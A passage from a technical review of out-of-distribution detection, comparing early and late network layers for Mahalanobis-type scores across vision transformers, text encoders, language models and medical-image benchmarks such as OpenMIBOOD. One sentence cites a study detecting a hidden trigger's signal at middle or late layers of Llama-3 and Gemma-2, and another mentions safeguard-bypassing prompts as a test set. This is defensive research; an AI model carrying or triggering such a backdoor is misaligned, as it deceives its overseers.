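A third option is to fit a separate mean and covariance for each token position and use the largest distance as the score. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does this at the last layer to detect failures in robots whose controller turns camera images and instructions into movements, and reports that scoring the positions separately helps. The method works when every input has the same number of tokens in the same order, which is rarely true of text.

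### Sparse features at four depths of a vision transformer

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared four depths of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1K: layers 4, 7, 10 and 13 by their count (the network has 12 blocks). At each depth they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's features as 2,048 numbers, sets all but the largest to zero, and learns to rebuild the original features from what remains. It kept 128 numbers at the two earlier layers and 384 at the two later ones. The score at each layer is the cosine similarity between the image's sparse list and the average list for the class the ViT predicts. Like the Mahalanobis score, it compares an input with a class centre, but ignores the covariance.

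They plotted the AUROC layer by layer for four OOD datasets:

| OOD images | Content | Shift | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | Photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes | Semantic | Final layer |
| Textures | Close-ups of surfaces and patterns | Semantic | Earlier layers |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs with artificial damage | Covariate | Earlier layers |
| ImageNet-R | Drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes | Covariate | Final layer |

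The rule that early layers catch changes in appearance and late layers catch new classes holds for NINCO and ImageNet-C but fails for the other two.

The Textures dataset counts as a semantic shift because a picture of, say, a bubbly surface has no ImageNet label. But such a picture also differs from most photographs in a simpler way, because one pattern fills the frame and there is no object or background. Early layers can detect this because they respond to local patterns. A late layer may instead place the picture near an ImageNet class with a similar surface, such as honeycomb or chain-link fence.

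ImageNet-R is the reverse case. A cartoon of a dog belongs to a known class but has unusual colours and outlines. Early layers may still not separate it well, because ImageNet's photographs already vary a great deal in colour and edges, which widens the early-layer distribution. The cartoon may also lack the fur and lighting that bring photographs of dogs close to their class centre, a difference that would appear in late layers. Karmacharya and colleagues didn't test either explanation. In both cases, the label "semantic" or "covariate" only indicates whether the image has a known class, while the best depth seems to depend on which features the image disturbs. Pacemakers on chest X-rays, a covariate shift that became detectable only late in the network, also suggest that the label doesn't determine the best depth.

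Karmacharya and colleagues mapped the sparse features at each layer in two dimensions, and the maps agree with the ImageNet-C results. At layers 4 and 7, the damaged images separate from the clean ones and cluster by type of damage. At the final layer, most of the damaged images overlap with the clean ones. Such maps distort distances, so they only illustrate the result.

Their benchmark against existing detectors gives a rough idea of how much the earlier layers are worth. These are AUROCs on the ViT-B/16:

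| OOD images | Mahalanobis, last layer | Sparse features, four layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (new classes close to ImageNet's) | 71.3% | 72.6% | 1.3 |
| NINCO | 86.4% | 87.3% | 0.9 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 96.0% | 96.4% | 0.4 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 92.3% | 92.9% | 0.6 |
| Textures | 89.3% | 95.3% | 6.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 92.6% | 98.1% | 5.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 93.8% | 98.6% | 4.8 |
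| Pictures of clothing | 93.4% | 98.2% | 4.8 |

The gain is about one point or less for ordinary photographs of new things and about five or six points for images that look unlike ordinary photographs. The two columns differ in method as well as depth, so the gain doesn't come from the choice of layers alone. But in a separate comparison that kept the method the same, adding the earlier layers raised the AUROC on every dataset.

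### Why the relative score gains nothing from early layers

Karmacharya and colleagues also added the earlier layers to two existing detectors. A nearest-neighbour score improved more than their own method did, though it started lower. The relative Mahalanobis score did not improve, and in some cases got worse.

The likely reason is the cancellation that also seems to have hurt the relative score near the input of the networks for skin photographs and breast ultrasound. The score subtracts the distance to the overall mean, which uses the covariance of all the training data, from the distance to the class mean. If an image lies five standard deviations from its class mean along a direction in which all the classes have the same mean, that deviation adds 25 to both squared distances, and the difference is zero. If the class means differ along that direction, the variance over the whole training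 set might be four times the variance within a class. For a class whose mean coincides with the overall mean, the deviation then adds only 6.25 to the second distance, and the difference is 18.75. The relative score therefore keeps a deviation only to the extent that the class means differ in the same direction, and they hardly do at early layers.

Karmacharya and colleagues left the ordinary Mahalanobis score out of this test. The cancellation doesn't affect that score, so it may behave more like the nearest-neighbour score, but their experiment can't confirm this.

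They also used the language model GPT-5.5 to write short descriptions of the sparse features and to judge whether an image's most active features matched its content. The features matched more often for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, and the gap was larger at later layers. This held for both semantic and covariate shifts. They warn that a mismatch at a late layer may originate earlier in the network, so the mismatch doesn't show where a shift arises.

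### Confidence at every layer of seven kinds of model

*Mysteries of the Deep*, by contrast, found little to gain from any single intermediate layer. It covers three kinds of vision model trained on image–text pairs (CLIP, SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder), three trained on images alone (DINOv2, MAE and MoCo-v3), and vision transformers trained with class labels. The ID data were ImageNet-1K, and the OOD data were iNaturalist, Textures and two scene datasets, SUN and Places. Most models had their highest AUROC and lowest FPR@95 at the final layer. The few exceptions included a lower FPR@95 at layer 3 of DINOv2 and some gains at early layers of a CLIP model built on a ResNet-50.

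For models with a classifier, this sweep feeds each intermediate layer's features into the final classification head and uses the highest softmax probability as the score. For models trained on image–text pairs, it normalises the features, applies the final projection, and compares the result with text embeddings of the class names. In the ResNets, whose intermediate layers have a different width, it first applies a fixed random projection to match the sizes. Neither method measures the distance between an input and the training data.

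The head was trained only on the last layer's features. At earlier layers, the information that distinguishes an unfamiliar image may lie in directions that the head ignores. CLIP's ViT-B/16 projects 768 numbers to 512, so it discards at least 256 independent directions of the normalised features. A shift confined to those directions could add 25 to the Mahalanobis distance without changing the confidence. In the models trained with labels, the head also gave nearly uniform probabilities at early layers, about 0.1% for each of a thousand classes, for familiar and unfamiliar images alike. The sweep therefore shows that confidence works best at the last layer, but not which layer would work best for a distance.

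The two studies suggest that the score affects how much earlier layers help. *Mysteries of the Deep* averaged the confidence of several layers, and the transformers trained with class labels hardly improved. Karmacharya and colleagues also used a transformer trained with class labels, but they compared its features with class centres and found that earlier layers improved detection on every dataset. The two studies also used different OOD data, so the score may not explain all of the difference.

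Textures stands out in *Mysteries of the Deep* too. With a CLIP ViT-B/16, averaging across layers chosen by an entropy criterion lowered the FPR@95 on Textures from 57.3% to 25.5%, but raised it on SUN from 37.4% to 45.6%. A sweep averaged over four datasets, three of which show new objects or scenes, can hide a large benefit from earlier layers on the fourth.

The final layer isn't always best under this kind of scoring either. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* also reuses the final projection at every layer, and it favoured early layers for tissue slides and middle layers for brain MRI.

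### Text encoders

*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) computed the Mahalanobis score and two other scores at every layer of BERT-type encoders trained to classify text. The experiments cover about 180 pairs of ID and OOD datasets in English, French, Spanish and German, with 2 to 150 classes.

The paper plots results by layer for a model trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. Detection performance varied widely with the layer and the OOD dataset, and the last layer was rarely the best. The paper concludes that the usual choice of the last layer is unjustified.

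Its averages support the last layer more than that conclusion suggests, at least for the Mahalanobis score. Over all models and dataset pairs, the last layer had an AUROC of 92%. Combining all layers with an isolation forest, an anomaly detector trained on the layer scores of familiar texts, reached 94%, while simply averaging the scores over layers reached 74%. The last layer looks worse in the paper's overall figures because they pool the Mahalanobis score with two others. At the last layer, cosine similarity also reached 92%, but the third score, which measures how central a point is among the training data, reached only 66%.

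The last layer can be the best single layer to use across OOD datasets even if it is rarely the best on any one of them. Suppose the last layer has an AUROC of 92% on each of three OOD datasets, while each of three earlier layers reaches 96% on a different dataset and 70% on the other two. The last layer is never the best, but it averages 92%, and each earlier layer averages about 79%. An earlier layer is therefore the better choice only when the OOD data is known in advance.

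The plain average did poorly even though equal widths should put all the layers on the same scale. One possible reason is that the study uses a separate covariance matrix for each class. With up to 150 classes, some may have fewer training texts than the layer has channels, which would leave their covariance matrices without an inverse. The scores would then depend on how the software handles such matrices, which could affect some layers more than others. The earlier layers may also detect less on average. The published averages don't separate these explanations.

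Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, give a reason to expect upper layers to work better. Lower layers of a language model mostly represent word forms and grammar, which familiar and unfamiliar texts share, while upper layers group texts by task-specific features. Their score measures how much a tiny change in one layer's features alters the next layer's, and they expected it to work best near the top. After training, the transformations had become smoother for familiar texts and had mostly stayed the same for unfamiliar ones, except on more complex tasks, where they became less smooth. This supports the idea that training a classifier creates much of the difference between the two groups. They used the Mahalanobis score only as a reference method and did not test it layer by layer.

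### Hidden layers of large language models

More recent work has moved from encoders to models that generate text. In these models, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token's vector is the natural choice to represent the whole text. *Layer by Layer* (2025) tested the embeddings from every layer on a standard collection of tasks and found that some intermediate layer beat the final one in nearly every task. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The tasks don't include OOD detection, and the best layer for each task was picked after seeing the results, so these improvements are an upper limit on what choosing a layer in advance would give. The finding shows only that a model's last layer isn't necessarily its best general representation of a text.

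Two studies apply the Mahalanobis distance at many layers of large language models for purposes related to out-of-distribution detection. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to judge whether an answer is correct, computing it for each generated token because averaging over the whole text may remove the useful signal. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a simplified version, which ignores correlations between channels, to the change each block makes. In that study, the signal of a hidden trigger appeared at middle depths in Llama-3 and late in Gemma-2.

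A layer can also contain useful information even when the distance score ranks inputs in the wrong order. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, used nine numbers per text to summarise how its internal features change across the layers of small language models, then computed a Mahalanobis distance on those numbers, with harmless texts as ID data. On hate speech, the distance had an AUROC of 44.4%, so it ranked hateful texts as slightly more familiar than harmless ones. A linear classifier trained with labels on the same nine numbers reached 64.4%.

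The reversal comes from the spread of the two groups. For any group of inputs with mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$, the average squared distance from the reference mean $\mu$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)\big]=(\nu-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu)+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C).$$

With nine features, the ID texts have an average squared distance of about 9. Suppose the OOD centre lies one standard deviation away, and the OOD texts have only 80% of the ID variance in every direction. The shift in the centre adds 1 and the spread adds 7.2, so the OOD texts average 8.2, less than the ID texts even though their centre is farther away. In Saghir's data, toxic and hateful texts had a more distant centre and a tighter spread. Stretching the hateful group until its spread matched that of the ID texts raised the AUROC to 54.5%. The same adjustment on spam, which had a wider spread,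 lowered the AUROC from 74.2% to 63.6%. The adjustment needs labels for the OOD texts, so it helps explain the failure but can't be used to fix it.

The reversal appeared again with separate sets of toxic comments and ironic tweets, but not with spam or with prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Ten earlier evaluations showed no other clear case. Toxic text is common in a language model's pretraining data, so it is unfamiliar only relative to the chosen reference texts. Still, an AUROC below 50% in a layer sweep doesn't prove that the layer lacks information. A similar case may be the segmentation network whose bottleneck ranked healthy brains as more familiar than tumour scans.

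Saghir also tested whether text length affected the scores. A different score, adapted from a published method that tracks features across layers, separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 91.9%. When he compared only messages of similar length, its AUROC fell to 53.0%. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis-type distance on the nine numbers changed little, from 82.8% to 84.8%. If a sweep over a language model's layers doesn't control for length, it could therefore pick the layer that encodes length best.

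### The backbone and the length of the features

Two large studies of vision models keep the Mahalanobis score at the end of the network and look elsewhere for improvement. Müller and Hein evaluated 44 ImageNet models on five OOD datasets: NINCO, SSB-Hard, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and Textures. With the ordinary score, the average FPR@95 ranged from 19.7% for the best model to 95.5% for the worst. Models with the same architecture also differed widely. The table shows four versions of a ViT-B/16, all pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection with different training recipes:

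| Recipe | ImageNet accuracy | FPR@95, ordinary features | FPR@95, normalised features |
|---|---|---|---|
| augreg | 84.5% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Original | 81.8% | 30.9% | 27.5% |
| miil | 84.3% | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| augreg2 | 85.1% | 54.2% | 38.2% |

The most accurate of the four models has the worst detector, and FPR@95 doubles from the first row to the last. Layer choice does not explain the difference, because all four figures come from the same layer of the same architecture.

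Müller and Hein attribute much of the variation to differences in the lengths of the feature vectors. The Mahalanobis score assumes that every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, which implies that vectors within a class have similar lengths. In the models where the score did badly, lengths varied much more than this, and short vectors got low distances whether or not the image was in-distribution. Their method, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance.

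A two-channel example shows how normalisation can help. Suppose class A has its mean at (10, 0) and class B at (0, 10), and each class has a standard deviation of 3 along the direction of its own mean and 1 across it. Averaging the two classes' covariances gives a shared variance of 5 on each channel. An unfamiliar image at (5, 5) has a squared distance of 25/5 + 25/5 = 10 from either class, compared with an average of 2 for ordinary images. Dividing each feature vector by its length removes almost all the variation along the means and leaves only a small variation in direction, so the same image has a squared distance of roughly 100. The invariance that makes batch normalisation irrelevant doesn't apply here, because dividing by the length isn't a linear map.

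Over the 44 models, normalisation lowered the average FPR@95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. For SwinV2-B it fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. It rose by two or three points for three models: a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers trained with the augreg recipe, whose feature lengths were already close to what the Gaussian assumption predicts.

Normalisation also fixed some failures that look as if they come from the choice of layer. Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds of simple artificial images, such as noise and plain colours, and counted a failure whenever the FPR@95 was 10% or more. The ordinary score failed on 14 of the 17 with a CLIP-based vision transformer and on 10 with a SwinV2 model. After normalisation it failed on none. Plain images activate few features and so produce short vectors, which the ordinary score rates as in-distribution. An early layer might have caught these images too, but the last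 layer already contained enough information to detect them.

Janiak and colleagues used the same five datasets with 12 transformer backbones and found a similar spread. The FPR@95 of the ordinary score averaged 37.2% and ranged from 25.3% to 45.7%. A ViT trained only on ImageNet-1K had the highest FPR@95, and a ViT first pretrained on ImageNet-21k was ten points lower. They related the differences to two properties of the ID features: the number of directions in which a point's nearest neighbours spread out, and how steeply the variance within classes falls from the largest direction to the smallest. The product of the two tracked detection well and was lower for models that detected OOD inputs better.

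They also generalised normalisation by dividing each vector by a power of its length:

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}.$$

With $\beta=0$ the features stay as they are, and with $\beta=1$ all vectors have length 1. At $\beta=0.5$, vectors of length 100 and 25 become vectors of length 10 and 5, so the difference in length shrinks. $\beta$ was chosen for each model from the two ID properties, without any OOD images. The average FPR@95 was 35.3% with the chosen values and 36.0% with full normalisation. Both improvements are small next to the 20-point gap between the best and worst backbones.

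The five shared datasets allow a rough comparison between changing the layer and changing the backbone. The sparse-feature method of Karmacharya and colleagues lowered the average FPR@95 on them from 44.7% for the last-layer Mahalanobis score to 38.8%, and about two thirds of that gain came from Textures. Changing the training recipe of a ViT-B/16 made a difference of up to 28 points. A better backbone therefore probably helps more than an earlier layer for photographs of new kinds of object.

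The comparison gives little evidence about blur, noise or a new scanner. All five datasets consist of images without an ImageNet label. Apart from the artificial images, neither Müller and Hein nor Janiak and colleagues tested changes in image quality, where the other sweeps found the largest gains from early layers. Neither group computed the normalised score at earlier blocks, so it remains open whether normalisation would remove or increase the advantage of earlier layers on Textures and ImageNet-C.

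## Benchmarks that compare one late layer with many layers

Two large benchmarks give opposite rankings of the same two Mahalanobis detectors. MDS computes the score only at the penultimate layer, while MDSEns ("MDS ensemble") is the weighted sum over layers that Lee and colleagues proposed. On natural photographs, Zhang and colleagues found that MDS outperformed MDSEns for every training set. On medical images, *OpenMIBOOD* ranked MDSEns first of 24 detectors and MDS fourth.

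Comparing MDS with MDSEns does not isolate the effect of depth, because *OpenMIBOOD*'s version of MDSEns also slightly changes the input pixels before scoring, and MDS does not. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, that change alone raised the last layer's AUROC on images of house numbers by more than four points.

### Natural photographs

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K) and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K, they used one pretrained ResNet-50. The table gives AUROCs.

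| Training data | Near-OOD, MDS | Near-OOD, MDSEns | Far-OOD, MDS | Far-OOD, MDSEns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.20% | 60.43% | 89.72% | 73.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.69% | 46.31% | 69.39% | 66.00% |
| ImageNet-200 | 61.93% | 54.32% | 74.72% | 69.27% |
| ImageNet-1K | 55.44% | 49.67% | 74.25% | 67.52% |

On CIFAR-10, MDSEns trails MDS by 24 points in near-OOD AUROC. On the other three training sets, its near-OOD AUROC is between 46% and 54%, about what guessing would give. Its near-OOD standard deviation across CIFAR-10 training runs is 0.26 points, against 2.40 for MDS, so its poor result there doesn't come from one unlucky network.

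MDS also did badly. Plain softmax confidence beat it in all eight comparisons, including by 21 points on near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K. The relative Mahalanobis score, which also uses only the penultimate layer, reached 76.99% on the same data. On ImageNet-1K, changing the formula at one layer made a difference of more than 21 points, compared with about six for adding the other layers.

Gram, another detector that uses intermediate layers, detects abnormal patterns in how the channels of a feature map vary together. On CIFAR-10 it scored 58.66% on near-OOD data and 71.73% on far-OOD data, close to MDSEns. On ImageNet-1K it scored 61.70% and 79.71%, better than both Mahalanobis detectors. Using several layers therefore doesn't guarantee a bad result on this benchmark.

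The choice of test images probably accounts for part of MDSEns's decline since 2018. Zhang and colleagues leave out two older sets of resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet photographs because obvious artefacts make detection trivial. If Lee and colleagues' lower blocks did well on these sets because of traces of resizing, they would lose much of their advantage on a benchmark without such traces.

This doesn't explain the far-OOD results on CIFAR-10, where the average over the four test sets is surprisingly low at 73.90%. Two of the sets, digits and house numbers, look so unlike CIFAR-10 photographs that early layers should help, and Lee and colleagues' sum over layers reached 98.4% on house numbers with a ResNet-34. The way the layer weights are fitted may be responsible for the low average.

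### Medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* extends Zhang and colleagues' code to three medical tasks. The tissue-slide task (MIDOG) is to classify small crops as dividing cells, lookalikes or neither. The endoscopy task (PhaKIR) is to recognise instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. The brain-scan task (OASIS-3) is to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from cognitively normal people using one type of MRI scan. Each task has covariate-shifted, near-OOD and far-OOD test sets.

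| Task and detector | Covariate-shifted | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, MDS | 58.60% | 63.21% | 90.91% |
| Tissue slides, MDSEns | 99.19% | 91.84% | 100.00% |
| Endoscopy, MDS | 56.04% | 76.48% | 51.47% |
| Endoscopy, MDSEns | 65.05% | 97.11% | 98.50% |
| Brain scans, MDS | 96.31% | 96.15% | 100.00% |
| Brain scans, MDSEns | 100.00% | 99.46% | 100.00% |

Averaged over the near-OOD sets of the three tasks, MDSEns reached 96.14% and MDS 78.61%. Like MDS, the detectors in second and third place rely on the penultimate layer. One of them, Residual, measures an image's deviation only along the directions in which the training features vary least. It reached 79.82%, about the same as MDS, which uses every direction. This fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding on CIFAR-10 that the low-variance directions of the last layer carry most of the detection signal.

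### Scanner and tumour on the tissue slides

The tissue slides allow the closest look at what MDSEns detects, because the scanner and the tumour do not always change together. MIDOG numbers its domains by tumour type and adds a letter to separate slides of the same tumour that have different sources of covariate shift. The classifier's training slides came from domain 1a. Domains 1b and 1c differ from it mainly in the scanner. Domains 5 and 7 contain other tumours but share the training slides' institute, stain and scanner. The remaining domains differ in both tumour and imaging conditions.

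Averaging the published AUROCs within these groups gives:

| | Same imaging conditions | Different imaging conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Same tumour type | (training domain) | MDS 58.6%, MDSEns 99.2% |
| Different tumour type | MDS 58.1%, MDSEns 72.6% | MDS 65.3%, MDSEns 99.5% |

MDSEns separates images almost perfectly when only the scanner is new, and adding a new tumour changes almost nothing. A new tumour alone is much harder to detect. In *OpenMIBOOD*, MDSEns reaches 98.95% on domain 6a, which has a tumour from another species and a different scanner and institute, but 71.50% on domain 5, where only the tumour differs.

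The gap is wider at a threshold that catches 95% of the OOD crops. The benchmark counts OOD images as positive, so FPR@95 is the share of ID crops flagged by mistake at that threshold. Its values for the slides are all multiples of 1/251, consistent with the 251 ID test crops. MDSEns flags 5 of these crops for domain 6a and 211 for domain 5, only slightly fewer than the 218 that MDS flags for domain 5.

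*OpenMIBOOD* marks the MDSEns results as potentially misleading because it attributes much of the detector's lead to covariate shifts, which are often the more prominent change in the benchmark's datasets. MDSEns is the only top-ranked detector that uses the early layers, where such shifts tend to appear.

A detector could win the near-OOD comparison on tissue slides without using any information about tumours. If it recognised the imaging conditions as well as MDSEns does, it would score 50% on domains 5 and 7 and about 99.5% on the other five, for an average of 85%. That is almost 20 points above the best of the 23 detectors other than MDSEns, which reached 65.8%.

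MDSEns also detects differences other than the scanner. On domains 5 and 7 alone it averages 72.6%, while the next-best detector averages 59.7%. Earlier layers may respond to differences in tissue texture between tumours, or to small, unrecorded differences in processing. The size of this lead is uncertain, because the 251 ID test crops come from only five slides, and crops from one slide resemble each other. An unusual slide among the five would shift every AUROC in the table.

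The label "near-OOD" also means different things in the two benchmarks. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the natural-image benchmark, defines near-OOD data as having only a semantic shift and far-OOD data as also having an obvious covariate shift. By that definition, only domains 5 and 7 of the slide data would count as near-OOD. Zhang and colleagues likewise try to keep covariate shift low in their near-OOD sets, for example by pairing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. The fairest medical comparison for their near-OOD MDSEns results is therefore the 72.6%, not the 91.84%.

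Even domains 5 and 7 fit the term "semantic shift" only loosely. The classifier's three labels still apply, since a dividing cell in a different tumour is still a dividing cell. *OpenMIBOOD* counts such data as near-OOD on the expectation that the classifier will be unreliable on them.

### Smoke, robots and other people's scans

In the endoscopy results, MDSEns fails to detect one covariate shift, medium smoke. The classifier learned from frames without smoke, and the covariate-shifted frames contain smoke from tissue coagulation. MDSEns detected heavy smoke with an AUROC of 84.43%, against 73.84% for MDS. On medium smoke its AUROC was 45.67%, so it ranked the smoky frames as slightly more familiar than the clean ones.

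*OpenMIBOOD* suggests that the features barely encode the smoke because the classifier attends mainly to regions with instruments, and the smoke is often elsewhere. This may explain why late layers fail, but it is less convincing for a detector that includes early layers, since their filters process the whole image.

Another possible explanation is how the benchmark divides its videos. The clean test frames all come from video 01, an operation that was not in the classifier's training data. The smoky test frames come from five videos, four of which also supplied the training frames. A smoky frame from one of those four may well look more like the training data than a clean frame from video 01. Consistent with this, 21 of the 24 detectors had an AUROC below 50% on medium smoke, and softmax confidence reached only 23.77%. Comparing smoky and clean frames from video 01 alone would remove the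 problem.

All three near-OOD sets for endoscopy come from other collections, so a new camera probably accompanies every new instrument. On Cholec80, which shows the same kind of operation with other instruments, MDSEns reached 96.65% and MDS 58.27%. *OpenMIBOOD* cropped a black border out of most of those videos to avoid giving the detectors an easy clue, but cropping and resizing may leave a trace in the sharpness of the image that an early layer could pick up. No endoscopy set is comparable to domain 5, where the same camera filmed new instruments, so the effects of the instruments and the camera can't be separated.

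The penultimate layer did well on another of these sets, which shows robotic instruments operating on pigs. The classifier labelled many of these images as graspers, with an average confidence of 94.04%, compared with 79.07% for its grasper predictions on ID images. Softmax confidence therefore had an AUROC of only 34.61%. In a two-dimensional map of the penultimate features, the robotic images lie near the grasper class, yet MDS on the same layer separated them from the ID images with an AUROC of 94.81%. The map may leave out the directions that separate them, because the Mahalanobis distance gives most weight to directions in which the training features hardly vary.

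Among the near-OOD and far-OOD sets for endoscopy, MDS did worst on the bowel polyps, with 40.20%, even though those images show a different organ and almost never contain an instrument. MDSEns reached 99.98% on the same images. The training classes include "no instrument", and the classifier gave that label to the polyps with higher confidence than it gave to ID images. Because the network learned to look for instruments, it may treat polyps like any other images without one.

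On the brain scans, MDS already did well, which left little room for improvement from the other layers. The largest gain, from 92.62% to 100%, was on scans from a machine that *OpenMIBOOD* had kept out of training. Scores rose from 94.65% to 98.47% on stroke lesions and from 93.80% to 99.98% on brain tumours.

Processing may have made detection easier here too. *OpenMIBOOD* resampled the stroke scans and removed the skull with the same software as for the training scans. The tumour scans came from an earlier competition whose organisers had already processed them. A near-perfect score on the tumour scans could therefore reflect the tumour, the scanner, the processing software or a mixture of these.

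### How the weights are fitted

MDSEns needs a weight for each layer, and *OpenMIBOOD* fits the weights by logistic regression on a validation set of ID and OOD images. The OOD part pools validation images from every near-OOD set in the benchmark. The validation and test slides are different but come from the same domains. Domain 7, for example, has four validation slides and 45 test slides. The MDSEns weights are therefore fitted on examples of every near-OOD shift in the test, while MDS uses no OOD examples.

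This advantage is real but doesn't account for the whole lead. The pool contains no covariate-shifted or far-OOD sets, yet MDSEns reached 98.56% and 99.82% on the two domains that differ mainly in the scanner, and 100% on both far-OOD sets of cell images. Weights that had learned to react to some changes of scanner and stain also reacted to others. (Some of the same scanners may appear in several domains, which would make this easier.)

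The pool also includes domains 5 and 7, so MDSEns's low scores there don't come from a lack of examples. Either no weighted sum of the layer scores separates these tumours well from the training tumour, or the weights that would do so worsen detection in the other five domains.

Zhang and colleagues also tune detectors on validation data related to the test data. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they use 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes, and the other Tiny ImageNet classes are part of the near-OOD test set. For ImageNet, they use 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, and the rest of OpenImage-O is part of the far-OOD test set. They don't state how they set the weights of MDSEns, but they probably use the same logistic regression as *OpenMIBOOD*, which builds on their code.

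If so, the two benchmarks differ more in their validation images than in how they fit the weights. The validation images for tissue slides include many from new scanners or with new stains, which early layers detect easily. The Tiny ImageNet images are photographs of objects, much like those in CIFAR-10. A regression on such images has little signal to fit, and the weights it finds can worsen detection on other images.

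Logistic regression can even give a useful layer a negative weight. If the layer scores of the ID and OOD images are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix $S$, and the OOD images have a mean score that is higher by the vector $d$, the regression approaches the weights

$$\alpha=S^{-1}d .$$

Suppose the scores from layers A and B each have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between them is 0.8, and the validation images raise the score by 1 at layer A and by 0.5 at layer B. The weights for combining the scores are 1.67 for A and −0.83 for B. Layer B gets a negative weight even though it responds to the shift, because subtracting its score cancels some of the random variation that the layers share. Combining the layers this way raises the AUROC on the validation images from 76.0% with layer A alone to 78.5%.

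If the test images are digits that raise the score at layer B by 3 and leave layer A unchanged, the weighted sum falls by 2.5. The detector then rates the digits as very familiar and ranks them almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of about 6%. Equal weights would have given 87% on the digits, though they scored 2.5 points lower on the validation images.

This could explain why MDSEns did so badly on the far-OOD data for CIFAR-10. It would also fit the small differences between training runs, since networks of the same design should have similar correlations between their layers and so receive similar weights. Printing the fitted weights and each layer's score on each far-OOD set would test this conjecture.

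### A second run on ImageNet-1K

*OpenMIBOOD* also ran its 24 detectors on the ImageNet-1K benchmark, where the opposite rankings largely disappear and one layer and many layers are practically tied on average. MDS reached 55.44% on near-OOD data and 74.25% on far-OOD data, the same as in Zhang and colleagues' table. MDSEns reached 54.48% and 74.51%, compared with 49.67% and 67.52% in theirs. Because the MDS results match to two decimals, both teams probably used the same network and images, so the difference of five to seven points must come from how each team set up MDSEns.

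The averages hide opposite results on different datasets:

| Images | MDS | MDSEns |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs of the same classes) | 51.72% | 51.15% |
| ImageNet-C (artificial damage) | 70.80% | 76.74% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 69.78% | 74.87% |
| SSB-Hard | 48.50% | 48.30% |
| NINCO | 62.38% | 60.66% |
| iNaturalist | 63.67% | 56.42% |
| OpenImage-O | 69.27% | 73.82% |
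| Textures | 89.80% | 93.30% |

Summing over layers gains five or six points on damaged images and renditions, and 3.5 on textures. It gains nothing on the two near-OOD sets and loses seven points on photographs of plants and animals. Except for OpenImage-O, this matches the results on tissue slides, where using many layers helps when the images look different and helps much less when only the subject is new. The gain on OpenImage-O may come from the weights, because if the second run used the same validation images as Zhang and colleagues, the regression was fitted partly on other photographs from that collection.

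Karmacharya and colleagues found the final layer of a vision transformer best for ImageNet-R, but they used a different detector, network and way of combining layers. A sum over layers can also beat the last layer even when the last layer is the best single one, if the other layers add information it lacks.

### Small and uniform training sets

The covariance matrix is also harder to estimate at the penultimate layer in the medical benchmark. MIDOG has 2,328 crops in its training domain, 251 of them for testing. If the validation part is about as large, some 1,800 remain for training. The ResNet-50 that *OpenMIBOOD* uses for the slides has 2,048 channels at the penultimate layer, so the covariance matrix there has no variance in at least 200 directions and no ordinary inverse. The first layers have only 64 or 256 channels, so the same crops give a usable estimate. By contrast, CIFAR-10 has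 50,000 images for the 512 channels of a ResNet-18.

Part of MDSEns's lead on the slides could therefore come from the poor estimate at the last layer. The brain-scan results are a reason not to rely too much on this explanation, because that classifier had only 857 training scans and its penultimate layer still detected near-OOD scans with an AUROC of 96.15%.

The endoscopy task has a related weakness. The 3,863 frames used to train its ResNet-18 come from only four operations, with 1,706 from a single one. Frames from the same video share the lighting, the camera and the patient's anatomy, so at every layer the covariance matrix describes the variation within those four operations and gives little information about how a fifth would look.

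Uniform training images should favour early layers. *OpenMIBOOD* reports an average standard deviation in pixel brightness of 0.148 for the tissue slides and 0.149 for endoscopy, against 0.226 for ImageNet-1K. If the pooled features of an early layer vary in the same proportion, a given change in brightness adds about 2.3 times as much to the squared distance on the slides as on ImageNet-1K. The real difference is probably larger, since one institute prepared and scanned all the training slides, while ImageNet's photographs come from many cameras.

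*OpenMIBOOD* suggests that the low variation and the small number of classes may explain why feature-based detectors do better on medical images than detectors based on the classifier's output. Training the slide classifier on several scanners at once would test whether low variation also explains MDSEns's lead. If it does, MDSEns's near-perfect scores on the other scanners should fall.

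## Whether the shifts that early layers detect harm the model

On tissue slides, a Mahalanobis score summed over many layers detects a new scanner almost perfectly. This is useful if the classifier makes more mistakes on slides from that scanner. If it classifies them as well as before, most of the rejected slides go to a human even though the classifier would have got them right. The AUROC is the same in both cases, because it measures only how well the detector separates the new scanner's slides from the others.

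### Three ways to mark a blurred dog

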